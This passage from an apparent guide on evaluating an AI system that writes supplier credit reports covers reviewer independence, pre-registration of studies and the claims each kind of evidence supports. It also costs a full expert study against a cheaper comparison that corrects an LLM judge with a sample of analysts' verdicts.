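If the developers control the people who carry out the protocol, they can get a favourable result without breaking any of its rules. They might hire lenient reviewers, stop hiring strict ones, or withhold a bad result. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them, although other rules changed at the same time.

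The pump maker could give these powers to its internal audit department, which has no stake in the system's success. The department would draw reviewers at random from a list of qualified analysts and pay them a fee that does not depend on their verdict. It could dismiss a reviewer only for reasons set in advance, such as missing most of the planted errors, and whoever decides should not know which reports the reviewer preferred. If the pump maker buys its reports from an outside company, it should commission the study itself, because the seller has the most to gain from a good result.

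Nobody with an interest in the result should be able to withhold it. Suppose a system falls exactly at the margin, so each study has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing it. A developer who runs ten studies and publishes only a favourable one has a 22% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Registering each study publicly before it starts, with a date for the results, lets readers notice when results are missing.

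Even an independent institute will repeat the mistakes of the developers' LLM judge if it uses the same judge, and human reviewers can cause a similar problem by pasting the reports into a chatbot. Arawjo notes that unauthorized use of AI increasingly affects ratings by online workers. The firm should have reviewers work on supervised computers, or at least ask them to cite the source passage that supports each serious criticism.

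### What the firm may say

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim:

| Evidence | What the firm may say |
|---|---|
| Higher coverage on the 60 suppliers used for tuning | "Source coverage rose on the suppliers we tuned on." |
| Higher coverage on new suppliers | "The system now cites more of the expected sources." |
| An LLM judge prefers the new reports on new suppliers | "This judge prefers the new reports." |
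| Judge's marks for both versions, each corrected with a random expert sample | "We estimate that experts would rate the new reports higher by this much, within this range." |
| Blind expert comparison with the old version, with sources and claim checks | "Experts judge the new reports better, and we found no increase in serious errors." |
| Blind non-inferiority test against analysts' reports, with claim checks | "For this kind of supplier, experts judge the reports no worse than our analysts' by more than the stated margin." |
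| Forecasts or randomised decisions, scored after the events | "The reports predict supplier problems, or support decisions, at least this well." |

A firm that wants to say without qualification that its reports are good needs the tests in both of the last two rows, because forecasts can be accurate even when managers can't follow the reasoning, and reviewers can approve reports whose forecasts turn out to be wrong. Every claim should name the version, the kind of supplier and the date of the test. For a claim that a new version improves on the old one, Chen and colleagues also ask developers to disclose how many candidates they tried, how they chose the final one, and what repairs people made to the system along the way.

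### The cost, and a cheaper study

The full study takes about 1,660 hours of expert work. In that time, analysts could write almost 240 supplier reports by hand, so a firm with a few hundred suppliers might spend as much on the test as it would save in the first year. The result also applies only to the frozen version tested, which the developers may want to replace within months.

This is a good reason not to run the full study for every update. It makes more sense before a firm stops employing analysts, or for a company that sells the same system to many customers and can spread the cost. But a firm that can't afford the study still lacks the evidence to claim that its reports are good.

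A cheaper study would compare the new version only with the old one, so nobody has to write new reports by hand:

1. An independent person draws 200 new suppliers, and both versions write a report on each.
2. An LLM judge that played no part in development compares every pair.
3. Credit analysts compare a random 40 of the pairs without knowing which version wrote which report. One analyst reads each pair with the sources, at 1.5 hours per report, for a total of 120 hours.
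4. An auditor checks two randomly drawn claims that bear on the contract decision in each of those 80 reports. At 25 minutes per claim, this takes 67 hours.
5. The firm uses the analysts' verdicts to correct the judge's, and publishes the result.

This takes less than 190 hours, about a ninth of the full study. The analysts' 40 verdicts alone would have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of about 72% for the new version. If the judge reaches a ρ² of 0.4, the corrected result can detect a preference of about 68%. But ρ² could easily be lower for two versions of similar quality. If it is below 0.2, the firm should drop the judge's verdicts and rely on the analysts'.

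Non-expert reviewers cost less, but they may miss improvements that experts would detect. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts and two non-experts rated each of 21 AI-written analyses, some by agents with extra instructions for the task. The experts rated the work of those agents 0.47 points higher, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.95. The non-experts' quality ratings differed by 0.26 points, with an interval of −0.25 to 0.80, so their ratings alone would not have established an improvement. The two intervals overlap widely, so the study is too small to show that experts are better at detecting differences.

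The cheaper study can also include forecasts, which take little extra expert time. Both versions can state the probability that each supplier's credit rating will fall within a year, and a program can score all 400 forecasts when the year is over.

If the study goes well, the firm can say that credit analysts preferred the new version's reports in a blind comparison on new suppliers, and it can state how many serious errors the auditor found in 80 claims sampled from the new version. If the auditor found none, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 4%. The firm cannot say that the reports match its analysts' work. If the analysts prefer the new reports in 55% of the pairs, the firm has to say that the study did not show which version was better.
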